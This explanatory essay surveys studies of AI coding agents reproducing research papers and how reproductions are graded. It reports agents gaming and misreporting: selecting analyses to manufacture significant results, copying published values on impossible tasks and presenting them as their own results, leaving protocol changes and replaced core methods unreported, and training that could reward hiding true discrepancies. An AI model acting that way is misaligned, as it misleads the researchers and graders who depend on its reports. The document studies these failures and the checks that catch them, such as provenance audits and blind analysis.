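In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether agents bend an analysis when asked for a certain kind of answer. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A fixed test would produce a statistically significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%.

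The agents could do this without inventing anything, by choosing among several groups and outcomes. Some adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem, because the set of analyses they adjusted for also depended on the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They run the chosen analysis on many smaller samples of the data and sort the samples by whether the result looks at least as favourable as the original. Fresh copies of the agent then analyse samples from both groups, and the researchers count how often they choose the same analysis:

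corrected p = *p* × *a*₁ ÷ (*p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀)

Here *p* is the reported p-value, *a*₁ is how often the copies choose the analysis when it looks favourable, and *a*₀ is how often they choose it when it doesn't. If the two rates are equal, the p-value stays the same. If *p* is 0.03, *a*₁ is 60% and *a*₀ is 25%, the corrected value is about 0.07, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%.

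An agent's account of its own behaviour was unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Agents don't always select for significance, though. On a well-known dataset about minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

A reproduction has to reach one particular number, whereas a compelling finding can be any significant result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to reproduction in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. They gave Claude Code and Codex the original code and data for 54 papers and set 221 tasks. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. In a second version, the agents also received the paper.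 A third version added a prompt to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agents received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
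| Code, data, paper and the prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

On the impossible tasks, the agents often took values from the paper and presented them as results. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the bottom row to the prompt, but for Claude Code they compare that row with the top one, where the agent didn't have the paper. The middle row shows that access to the paper was enough to cause the drop. The prompt seems to have made a difference only for Codex. With ten tasks and three runs, each percentage is out of 30 attempts, so Claude Code's rise from 63.3% to 70.0% is a difference of two attempts.

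Codex's overall score rose because it gave up less often. Its failure rate fell from 12.2% with the paper alone to 0.5% with the prompt. Some of this was probably useful persistence, but when a task is possible, the correct answer is usually in the paper, so a copied number can score as well as one produced by a repaired program. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill from their integrity, and pressure to match published numbers may improve skill while damaging integrity.

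A user could test for this by giving fresh copies of the agent the same paper with the target changed from 79.5% to, say, 81.5%. If the agents' results shift toward the altered number, those results are not coming from the experiment alone.

Falck and colleagues built something similar, though their purpose was to test how well Faraday handled new tasks. In ten of Faraday's extra tasks, a language model had changed the paper's claim, usually by reversing it. For example, one original figure shows that training with the Adam optimizer can become unstable without a step called bias correction, and the altered version shows that the step is unnecessary. If the original is right, a faithful experiment should contradict the altered paper. But the judge's usual criteria reward support for the paper's claim, so an agent that honestly contradicted a false claim could lose marks.

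### How people handle a known answer

Human researchers also adjust their methods when they know the answer. Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2021), in *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research*, obtained the raw data for 46 psychology articles and tried to recompute 232 key results. They recovered 163 (70%), often after a lot of trial and error, but for 18 of these they had to depart from the analysis described in the article.

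Trying variants was reasonable here because the targets were precise. Each result included a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, and few wrong analyses would reproduce all of them. If a wrong variant has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so, trying 20 independent variants gives about a 4% chance of a false match. If the target were instead an accuracy figure with a tolerance of half a point, a wrong program might match 1 time in 15, and 20 variants would give a false match about three quarters of the time. The 18 recovered results are therefore good evidence of which analyses the original authors ran. They also suggest that the articles described those analyses incorrectly or incompletely, so a reproduction that followed the text would not have matched the published numbers.

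Physicists worry that new measurements drift toward accepted values. The best-known example comes from Richard Feynman's 1974 speech *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements crept up toward the right value instead of jumping to it, because physicists looked for a mistake when their number was far above Millikan's and didn't look so hard when it was close.

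Feynman gave no figures, but some are available for the speed of light. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the available measurements into a recommended value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value, 299,792.458, is higher by more than four times that uncertainty. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely with one another, and all were too low. The experimenters' expectations may have contributed, but similar equipment faults could have produced the same pattern.

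Physicists responded with *blind analysis*, in which they hide the answer from themselves until they have settled the method. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an early case from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked the machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees and did not measure it until the rest of the analysis was complete.

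In modern experiments, physicists often work with a result that has been shifted by a constant they don't know. They can still see whether a correction moves the number up or down and whether two parts of the data agree, but not whether the number is close to the accepted value. They remove the constant once they agree that the analysis is finished.

### What the model already remembers

Withholding a paper doesn't hide its results from an agent whose language model was trained on it. Falck and colleagues accept that leading models were trained on some of the papers in Faraday's tasks, including their figures. They argue that the agent still has to work out how to produce a figure, because the papers don't record that process. This is a fair point about learning to do research, but an agent that remembers the shape of a curve can still adjust its work to match it. Faraday's tasks also allow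 internet access, so an agent could look for the original figure, which was blacked out partly to make such cheating easier to detect.

The available tests have found little sign that memory explains the agents' success. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before their models' training cutoff with five from after it and found no significant difference, though with so few papers they could have missed a moderate difference. Alizadeh and colleagues also found similar accuracy before and after the cutoff. They then asked the agents to identify the 54 papers from code and data with the names removed. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for 11% of the papers, and Codex did so for none.

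In the same study, however, both agents scored 100% on the social science tasks in CORE-Bench when the files included titles and authors' names. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed these, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had been retrieving answers. That may be partly right, but Codex also failed to produce an answer on 16.7% of the anonymised tasks, compared with none before, so removing the titles and names may have made some packages harder to run. This explanation fits Claude Code's drop less well, because its failure rate rose by only about 1 point.

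A model may also remember the original code without remembering any results. In the political party example, an agent might choose 200 because it guessed sensibly, looked carefully at the data or had seen the code. Its result would match in all three cases, but only the first two would show that another researcher could reproduce the work from the paper and data.

The physicists' secret constant could help with memorised results. Suppose a separate computer holds the labels of the test images, scores each submission and adds the same hidden amount, perhaps −2.7 points, to every accuracy it returns. The agent can still see that one version of its program is 0.8 points better than another, but it can't tell which version matches the 79.5%, even if it remembers that figure. This would require a test set whose labels the agent can't obtain elsewhere, which rules out most popular public datasets.

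### Finding bugs with known answers

Blinding also makes bugs harder to find, because comparing a result with a known value is one of the best ways to catch them. Physicists test a new instrument on a known quantity before using it to measure an unknown one. In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was writing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

Kohler and colleagues' experiment shows what agents lose when they can't see the published numbers. An informal look at the coefficients furthest from the originals suggested that most of the gaps came from differences in units. For example, a paper might report dollars while its dataset is in cents. An agent that could see the published coefficient would notice that its own was 100 times too large. The blinded agents couldn't make that comparison, so the grading program corrected some of these gaps afterwards by rescaling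 values that were off by a power of ten.

A user who wants a working program as soon as possible should show the agent everything, including the published numbers. The user can still inspect the code, and knowing the target can save hours of searching for a misplaced decimal point. Hiding the numbers matters more when nobody will read the code closely, because the match then has to serve as evidence.

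### Showing some numbers and hiding others

Hitchcock and Sober's argument suggests a compromise in which the agent debugs against some of a paper's numbers and the user checks the rest after freezing the code. Most papers report enough numbers for this. The subtitle of *Building to the Test* (2026), which used hidden checks to score software written by coding agents, suggests why this is worth doing: "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested".

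How much the hidden numbers help depends on which ones they are. Suppose faithful and unfaithful code are equally likely at first, and the agent revises its program until it matches a visible accuracy. As in the earlier example, faithful code gets there 80% of the time and unfaithful code 60%. The user then checks a hidden number. The percentages are again invented:

| Hidden number | Faithful code that matched also matches this | Unfaithful code that matched also matches this | Probability of faithfulness after both matches |
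|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57% |
| F1 score on the same test images | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Accuracy on a second dataset | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Accuracy on a second dataset, with five independent tries | almost 100% | 67% | 66% |

The F1 score again adds little. The second dataset adds much more, but only if the agent gets one try. An agent that may resubmit after learning whether it passed can treat the hidden number as another target, even if it never sees the value.

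In the running example, the user could sensibly show the agent the standard method's accuracy of 77.5% and hide the new method's 79.5%. The two methods probably share most of their code, including the data loading, the training loop and the scoring. The agent can debug this shared code against the visible number, then add the new component and submit. It would have no visible number to help it find a bug in the new component, but that is also the part the user most needs to test.

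Kohler and colleagues already use a mild version of this. Under their instructions, a description of a paper's methods leaves out coefficients, p-values and the direction of effects, but includes the expected sample size if the paper states it. An agent that removes the wrong people from the data can then notice that it has 1,200 respondents where the paper had 1,365, without learning anything about the effect it has to estimate.

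Removing numbers from a paper takes more work than choosing which ones to remove. The main result may appear in the abstract, the introduction, a figure and the conclusion, and the user has to remove it from all of them. The user also has to remove the stated improvement, because an agent that knows the standard method scores 77.5% and the new one is 2 points better can calculate the new method's score. If a paper reports only one number, the user can't show some numbers and withhold others.

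None of these studies compared full, partial and no access to the targets in a reimplementation. Alizadeh and colleagues came closest, but their agents had the original code and received either the whole paper or none of it. A proper trial would give the same agents the same papers under all three conditions, then have experts read the code to judge whether it followed the paper. Counting matches wouldn't be enough, because agents that could see every number would have an advantage even if their code wasn't faithful.

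## What does a failure to match show?

An agent that can't see the target will miss it more often, and someone then has to find out why. Suppose the agent in the running example gets 76.0% where the paper reports 79.5%. There are five main explanations, and different evidence points to each:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer's error | The agent forgot to rescale the images | The agent also misses the standard method's 77.5%, and a second, independent program does better |
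| Unstated detail | The paper omits the learning rate | Plausible learning rates give anything from 74% to 80%, or the authors supply the value and the gap closes |
| Random variation | An unlucky seed | Further seeds give results on both sides of 79.5% |
| Different software or scale | The agent used a newer library or trained for a tenth as long | The authors' code gets 79.5% with the old library and 76.0% with the new one, or the gap shrinks with longer training |
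| Error in the original | The authors' training set contained test images | The published number conflicts with others in the paper, or adding the suspected mistake raises the agent's result to 79.5% |

Most of these checks require extra runs, so a user with a single miss usually has to rely on probabilities. Suppose that 15% of published numbers like this one are wrong. Faithful code matches a correct number 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and never matches a wrong one. Unfaithful code matches 10% of the time in either case. The likely cause of a miss then depends on how good the agent is:

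| After a miss, the chance that... | Agent is faithful half the time | Agent is faithful 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| the code is unfaithful | 74% | 24% |
| the published number is wrong | 23% | 39% |
| the code is faithful and the number is right | 14% | 40% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because the code and the number can both be wrong at once. A miss by the weaker agent raises the chance of a wrong number only from 15% to 23%. A miss by a better agent is stronger evidence against a paper, but an unlucky seed or an unstated detail is still about as likely as a wrong number.

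The 15% is a guess. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that found an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025. Experts reviewed 316 of the checker's findings across several conferences and journals and confirmed 263. But the mistakes include slips in formulas and figures, many of which may not affect the number a grader would use as a target.

### How often people fail

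The best-known figure for how often people succeed in reproducing papers comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019). Raff had spent years reimplementing machine learning papers, many of them for a software library, and succeeded with 162 of 255 (63.5%). These figures exclude any paper whose code Raff had seen before reproducing it.

A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The standard for a claim depended on what it was about:

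- A speed-up had to be of the same order of magnitude, so 300 times faster could confirm a claim of 700 times.
- In comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings had to agree with the paper.
- As a last resort, Raff compared the numbers themselves and accepted anything within 10% of the published value, or better.

Under the last rule, 71.6% would pass against a target of 79.5%, so most of the 93 failures were probably not near misses.

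Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten had a statistically significant association with success. The strongest association was with readability, which Raff measured by the number of readings needed to produce a nearly complete implementation. Raff reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This measure partly reflects how well the attempt was going, so it would be hard to use to predict success. Raff reproduced papers more often when they specified their settings and less often when they had many equations per page. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster.

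Papers with more tables also did better, though papers with more graphs did not. Raff suspects that exact numbers in a table help by giving the reproducer a target. If so, agents lose this same help with debugging when the target numbers are hidden from them.

For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors. Raff reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. This suggests that the papers lacked necessary information, because the authors' answers would seldom have helped if most failures had come from false results. But authors who answer questions may also write better papers, and Raff may have tried harder after getting a reply. Raff kept no record of why each attempt failed but remembers unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false.

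Some failures might have become successes with more time. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. Raff therefore suggests analysing reproductions the way medical researchers analyse survival times, where a patient still alive when the study ends counts as an unfinished observation. An agent's failure to match the published numbers after an hour would then count as an unfinished reproduction.

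Gundersen and colleagues, who allowed 40 hours per study, think Raff's 63.5% is probably too high, because Raff worked on a narrow range of methods and had a lot of practice with them. Their own results depended heavily on what the original authors had shared:

| Materials | All completed experiments agreed | Some agreed | None agreed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 studies) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
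| Data only (15 studies) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Raff found no significant association between released code and success. This doesn't contradict the table, because Raff never used the code and Gundersen and colleagues did.

The first column includes only experiments that the team finished. In Gundersen and colleagues' published table, one study counts as a full success even though the team completed only one of its ten experiments. The study with 46 completed experiments, about three quarters of which agreed, counts only as a partial success. A reproducer who attempts more of a paper has more chances to find a disagreement.

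Poor descriptions were a common problem here too. In 12 of the 22 studies, the article described the implementation ambiguously. In five, the dataset available online differed from the one the article specified, and none of those five was even partly reproducible. Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of their blinded agents' errors to incomplete or incorrect descriptions. When Iversen and colleagues used an agent to audit the code of 87 NeurIPS 2025 papers, it reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the text and the code.

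### The Chinchilla scaling law

Sometimes a miss does expose a wrong original. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between making a language model larger and training it on more text. They trained over 400 models and analysed the results in three ways. The work became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they then built. Their third analysis fitted this formula:

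L(N, D) = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

L is the model's loss (its prediction error), N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in the paper, reading each model's size and computing budget from the position of a point and its loss from the colour. They got noticeably different estimates from the 240 points they used:

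| Quantity | Original estimate | New estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| β ÷ (α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The value in the last row determines how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. If it is 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

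The largest gap is in B, where the new estimate is five times the old one, but B is so uncertain that this difference isn't statistically significant. The much smaller differences in E and β are significant, so a grader that used percentage differences would have wrongly focused on B.

Besiroglu and colleagues could rule out several explanations for the mismatch. Their data covered only some of the original models, but resampling it showed that chance would almost never produce differences this large. They could also rule out a poor fit on their side, because when both sets of estimates are put into the formula, the new ones predict the losses of the same 240 points more accurately. Errors in reading the graph were harder to exclude.

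The original paper also contained two warning signs. Its third analysis implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two implied about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla itself. The second sign was a confidence interval for β ÷ (α + β) that ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the original would need about

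240 × 50² = 600,000

training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

After the first version of the replication came out, one of the original paper's lead authors found the cause. The team's program had averaged the error over the data points instead of adding it up. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it made the error, and every improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum. The same thing happened when the team refitted the formula to resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The estimates barely moved from their starting values, which made them look extremely precise.

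Rounding caused a second problem. The paper prints β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the formula's data term about 13% too large. It accounted for most of the poor fit to the data, but correcting only the rounding would not have fixed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.

The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two analyses. The failure to match therefore strengthened the paper's main recommendation, although it showed that some published numbers were wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the recommendation in other ways and also found it robust.

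### Criticisms from 111 physics papers

Agents can find problems of this kind too. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce 111 papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates material properties from quantum mechanics. A new agent had two to four hours for each paper. Of 571 values, 75.8% came within 5% of the published number and 83.2% within 10%, and the median difference was 0.9%. But the agents decided which calculations were feasible, and the 571 values exclude those they chose not to attempt.

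The agents were told only to reproduce the papers, but they also raised 88 substantive criticisms of 47 papers. Huang classified 21 of these as errors in the paper. Others concerned biased methods, missing corrections or omitted details.

One case shows how an agent can narrow down the cause of a miss. A paper reported an energy gap of 571 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) in a single layer of tungsten disulfide, but the agent got 429 meV. The agent had also calculated the gap in a related material, molybdenum disulfide, and come within 2% of the paper's value, so a general fault in its set-up was unlikely, though it could still have treated tungsten incorrectly. The agent attributed the mismatch to the paper's custom pseudopotential, a simplified description of an atom's inner electrons. Huang later compared the result with laboratory measurements of 400 to 410 meV, which are much closer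 to the agent's value than to the paper's.

In the other case, a paper gave vibration frequencies of about 510 to 680 units for a compound of iron, tantalum and aluminium. The agent got frequencies between about 180 and 330, first with one set of pseudopotentials and then with a set from a different collection. The paper's qualitative conclusion that the compound is stable still held.

Huang reports that 85 of the 88 criticisms appeared only after the agent had run a calculation, 49 of them when a successful calculation disagreed with the paper. One of the three exceptions was an energy so large that it was clearly wrong without a calculation. However, when language models reclassified the criticisms without seeing the earlier labels, the share that depended on running a calculation fell from 97% to 72%. In many cases the agent had already noted the concern while reading, and the calculation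 only quantified it.

A reproduction can lead to criticism of a paper even when the numbers agree. Huang and an agent spent a week getting old simulation software running for a paper on very small transistors. Several bugs in the software partly cancelled out for the device shapes in the paper, so separating them meant simulating other shapes. Huang then had the agent examine the paper more closely, and it pointed out that the paper had assumed no electrical resistance at the contacts. The agent concluded that with realistic resistance, the paper's claim fails for the smallest device, which is 5 nanometres long. The paper's published peer reviews had not raised this objection.

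However, the agent also drew a straight line through three vibration frequencies and mistook an artefact of the fit for a physical finding. A reviewer caught this by reading Huang's paper. The correction did not affect the criticism about resistance, but the mistake shows that an agent's objections need checking as much as the papers do.

### When reproducers disagree

In Hugging Face's challenge to reproduce ICML 2026 papers, many people used agents to work on the same papers. Abubakar Abid of Hugging Face described the results in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026). According to a summary by the website Plushcap, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and all the claims in 266. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified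 or contested, and different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

The real errors included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began corrections, but reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

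Teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same claim because they tested different things. A commenter replying to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, recounted the public records and found 405 claims, from 240 papers, with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. One claim was that a mathematical result held for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 and found that the result failed. Another participant tested four smaller values, where it held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The same language model judged both logbooks and accepted both verdicts because each logbook contained evidence for its conclusion. The commenter thought ProCreations had run the better experiment because the claim explicitly included 2/3.

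Other falsifications didn't involve an experiment. In one *Reproducibility logbook*, a participant rejected a claim because the challenge's wording of a formula differed from the theorem in the paper. This is evidence of a mistake in the challenge's list of claims, not in the theorem. In a *Falsification logbook*, another participant rejected all six claims from a paper on reasoning in language models after recalculating them from the paper's tables. One claim gave a drop of 45%, but the participant calculated 35%. Checks like this take little effort and can catch real errors, but they don't test whether anyone else would get the numbers in the tables.

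The challenge's rules allowed differences from the original experiments that could by themselves cause a failure to match. Hugging Face told agents to attempt every paper, even those without code or data. Agents could replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the original model wasn't the subject of the research. They had to label small-scale experiments as "toy", but not experiments that only changed the model. A failure with a different model may only show that the finding doesn't carry over to that model.

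*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes a separate effort by a group called SAI that focused on the 168 papers ICML had chosen for talks. SAI completed attempts on 105 of them. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Common problems included missing files, incomplete instructions, code that no longer ran and results that disagreed with the paper. The low scores are good evidence that the papers are hard to reproduce, but we can't tell from them how many are wrong.

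### Credit for a correct miss

A grader that gives credit only for matches fails agents that avoid mistakes like those in the gzip paper. If a benchmark has 100 papers and the targets for 15 of them are wrong, an agent that follows every paper faithfully and explains every wrong number can score at most 85, while an agent that adjusts its code until the numbers agree can score 100.

The problem gets worse if the score is used to train agents. Suppose an agent has good evidence that the published 79.5% is wrong and that the method gets 76.0%. If it reports this, it gets no reward. If it instead tunes the program and has a 60% chance of reaching 79.5%, its expected reward is higher. Training would then teach the agent to hide its most useful discoveries. Faithful reproductions can also lose reward because of random variation, which may explain some of RECLAIM's apparently faithful misses.

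Hugging Face's challenge avoided this penalty by awarding two points for either a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and none for anything else. The challenge page, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), also lists a $500 prize in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result.

But equal credit creates a different temptation, because misses are easier to produce than matches. An agent usually has to get many things right to match 79.5%, and a single bug can make it miss. If the judge accepts a falsification without looking for such bugs, an agent that stops at its first miss gets as much credit as one that works another day to find its own mistake. ProCreations had 267 accepted falsifications, 142 of them on claims for which another participant had a "verified" verdict. Some of those falsifications may well be correct, as the one at 2/3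 seems to be, but the points don't depend on which side is right.

A sensible rule would give full credit for a miss only if the agent also provides evidence against the other explanations. Besiroglu and colleagues' replication would meet this standard, as would the tungsten disulfide result, at least once Huang had added the laboratory measurements. An agent that reports only 76.0% would get no credit for a falsification, though it could still get credit for faithful code. When two teams disagree about a claim, the organisers could withhold the points until someone has compared the experiments. Doing this for 405 such claims would take a lot of work, but far less than reviewing all 35,908.

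Human researchers have had similar trouble getting credit for finding mistakes. *Position* (2025) proposes that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, because flawed papers waste the time of people who build on them. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces an official reproducibility track that is open to rigorous tests of published claims, whether the reproduction succeeds, partly succeeds or fails.

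## What should be checked besides the final number?

Evidence that explains why a reproduction missed the published number can also test a reproduction that matched it. If an agent gets 79.3% where the paper reports 79.5%, a grader can trace the agent's number to a run, compare the code with the paper, measure other quantities, change the inputs or the target, or collect new data. Each check catches some false matches and misses others. The checks range in cost from less than a dollar to the cost of a new study.

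### Tracing the number to its run

A provenance audit traces the reported number back to the command, code and data that produced it. It catches numbers that the agent copied, typed in or took from the wrong experiment. It can miss a mistake in a properly recorded experiment, because the number does come from the logged run, even though the program was wrong.

The audit takes little work if the agent keeps good logs. RECLAIM's auditor reads a run's records in minutes and never repeats the experiment. Fixed code then turns the auditor's findings into a verdict. If the auditor gives a score of 8 but also records that it found no evidence that the experiment ran, the code lowers the score to 1.

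The agents' command logs are a weak point in RECLAIM because the agents could edit the folder that held them, and nothing would have detected a change. Salunkhe and colleagues told the auditor to treat the logs as unverified claims, but it would be safer to also save a copy where the agents can't access it.

The auditor's F1 was 0.82 against human graders who did not see its scores, which still allows a fair number of disagreements. If the human graders passed 73 runs, as the auditor did, then both passed about 60 of the same runs, and each passed about 13 that the other failed. PaperBench's judge reached 0.83, but on individual rubric items, which are narrower questions than whether a whole reproduction succeeded. Only one person graded each RECLAIM run, so the comparison can't show how often two people would have agreed.

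#### Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A reported number can appear in the agent's files and still lack proper support. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that nine AI agents had written about open scientific problems. These were original studies, not reproductions, but readers of both need to know where each number came from. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as a different result. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated this share at 81%.

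One agent reported a single seed's result as an average over three seeds. Another reported 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum computing method, but the only 1.57 in its files was a step's running time in seconds. An agent reproducing a paper could similarly mislabel a number by reporting accuracy on its validation images as accuracy on the test images.

Simply searching the files for the reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label an entry in the files, E:

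score = (words in both C and E) ÷ √(words in either × words in C)

The program repeats the search with ten nearby wrong values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than that of every wrong value. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a reported result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11.

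People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified had proper support. But the program certified only about a third of the properly supported numbers, and most of those it left uncertified also had proper support, so a grader can use it to accept numbers but not to reject them. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Among numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 had proper support.

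### Comparing the code with the paper

A claim-by-claim comparison divides the paper into statements to look for in the code, such as the batch size or the order of two training stages. A person or a language model finds the lines that implement each statement and marks the statement as implemented, contradicted or missing. This can catch a missing component, even one that hardly affects accuracy. It can't check details that the paper leaves out, and it will miss extra steps in the code unless the grader also checks the code against the paper.

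SA-Bench's 30 papers contain about 50 such claims each. If a person needs five minutes per claim, checking one reproduction takes about four hours, so most graders will want a language model to do at least the first pass.

In *Beyond Execution* (2026), Yu, Xu and colleagues describe ABE-Ralph, a system that gives the agent an experiment contract before it starts. The contract is a structured file that lists the required components, the dataset, the comparison methods and the metric. It also limits how the agent may respond to problems. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

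After the run, ABE-Ralph makes three checks, and the reproduction has to pass all of them:

- **Numbers.** The new method beats or loses to the comparison method as it did in the paper, and the result is within a set tolerance.
- **Logic.** The code, logs and results are consistent with the contract, without shortcuts such as typed-in values.
- **Structure.** The program contains the required components, and its functions call one another much as they do in a reference version.

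Yu and colleagues examined 30 reproduction runs and found 13 free of shortcuts. Sixteen left part of the work undone, six changed the protocol without reporting it, and five omitted or replaced the core method. Some runs had more than one problem. In one case, the paper's system was supposed to look up documents and then generate answers from them, but the generator did not compile. The agent replaced it with a search for exactly matching text, which matched the metrics without any training, so a grader that compared only the numbers would have passed the run.

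The researchers also removed each check in turn. The average score was 44.2 with every check in place, and it fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the logic check. This suggests that the numerical check contributes least, but the score is an overall grade for the reproduction and doesn't show how many false matches each check caught.

The structural check can pass a program in which a component is present but has no effect. It would also miss the weight decay that was 64 times too weak in the earlier example, because that error leaves the structure unchanged. It could also fail a faithful program because its unusual layout doesn't resemble the reference.

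#### Reading code without running it

A language model can often find problems just by reading. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub while trying to use the code of 1,149 machine learning papers. They gave agents each paper and its code, hid the reports, and asked for a ranked list of likely obstacles to reproduction. The agents could not run the code or use the internet.

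The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, cost $1.26 per run. On papers from a 2026 conference, its first ten suggestions included something related to a reported problem for 89.7% of papers, and the exact problem for 59.7%. It identified only 25.4% of individual problems exactly. The share of papers for which it identified a problem exactly fell to 50.7% when it had the code but not the paper. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the suggestions matched the reported problems, and may have favoured its own wording.

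Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of at most 3.5% by counting how often an agent still reported problems that the papers' authors had since fixed, so an invented complaint about something else would not count. They also reviewed 89 top-ranked suggestions that matched no report and found concrete evidence for all of them. However, every paper in the collection had at least one reported problem, so the experiment doesn't show how agents respond to code that has none.

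The agents were best at spotting wrong set-ups and missing files. They were worse at detecting programs that finish normally but print a wrong number, the kind of fault that matters most when matching published numbers. Reading the code is therefore a good first step that can prevent a pointless run, but someone still has to run the code.

### Checking other numbers

It takes seconds to check intermediate quantities against the paper, such as the number of weights in the model or the number of training images left after filtering. Some quantities can be checked without a published value. With the usual classification loss and ten categories, an untrained network should start with a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. A starting loss of 4.6, which is ln 100, would suggest that the agent set up the network for 100 categories.

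These checks catch wrong data and wrongly built models, but they miss later mistakes, such as a learning rate that never decreases. Small trial runs are less useful than comparisons with the paper. They appeared in 62% of RECLAIM's successful runs and 49% of its failures. In one RECLAIM run, the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote it and compared the new version with the original. On another paper, the same agent replaced a software package without checking the replacement, and the auditor disqualified the run.

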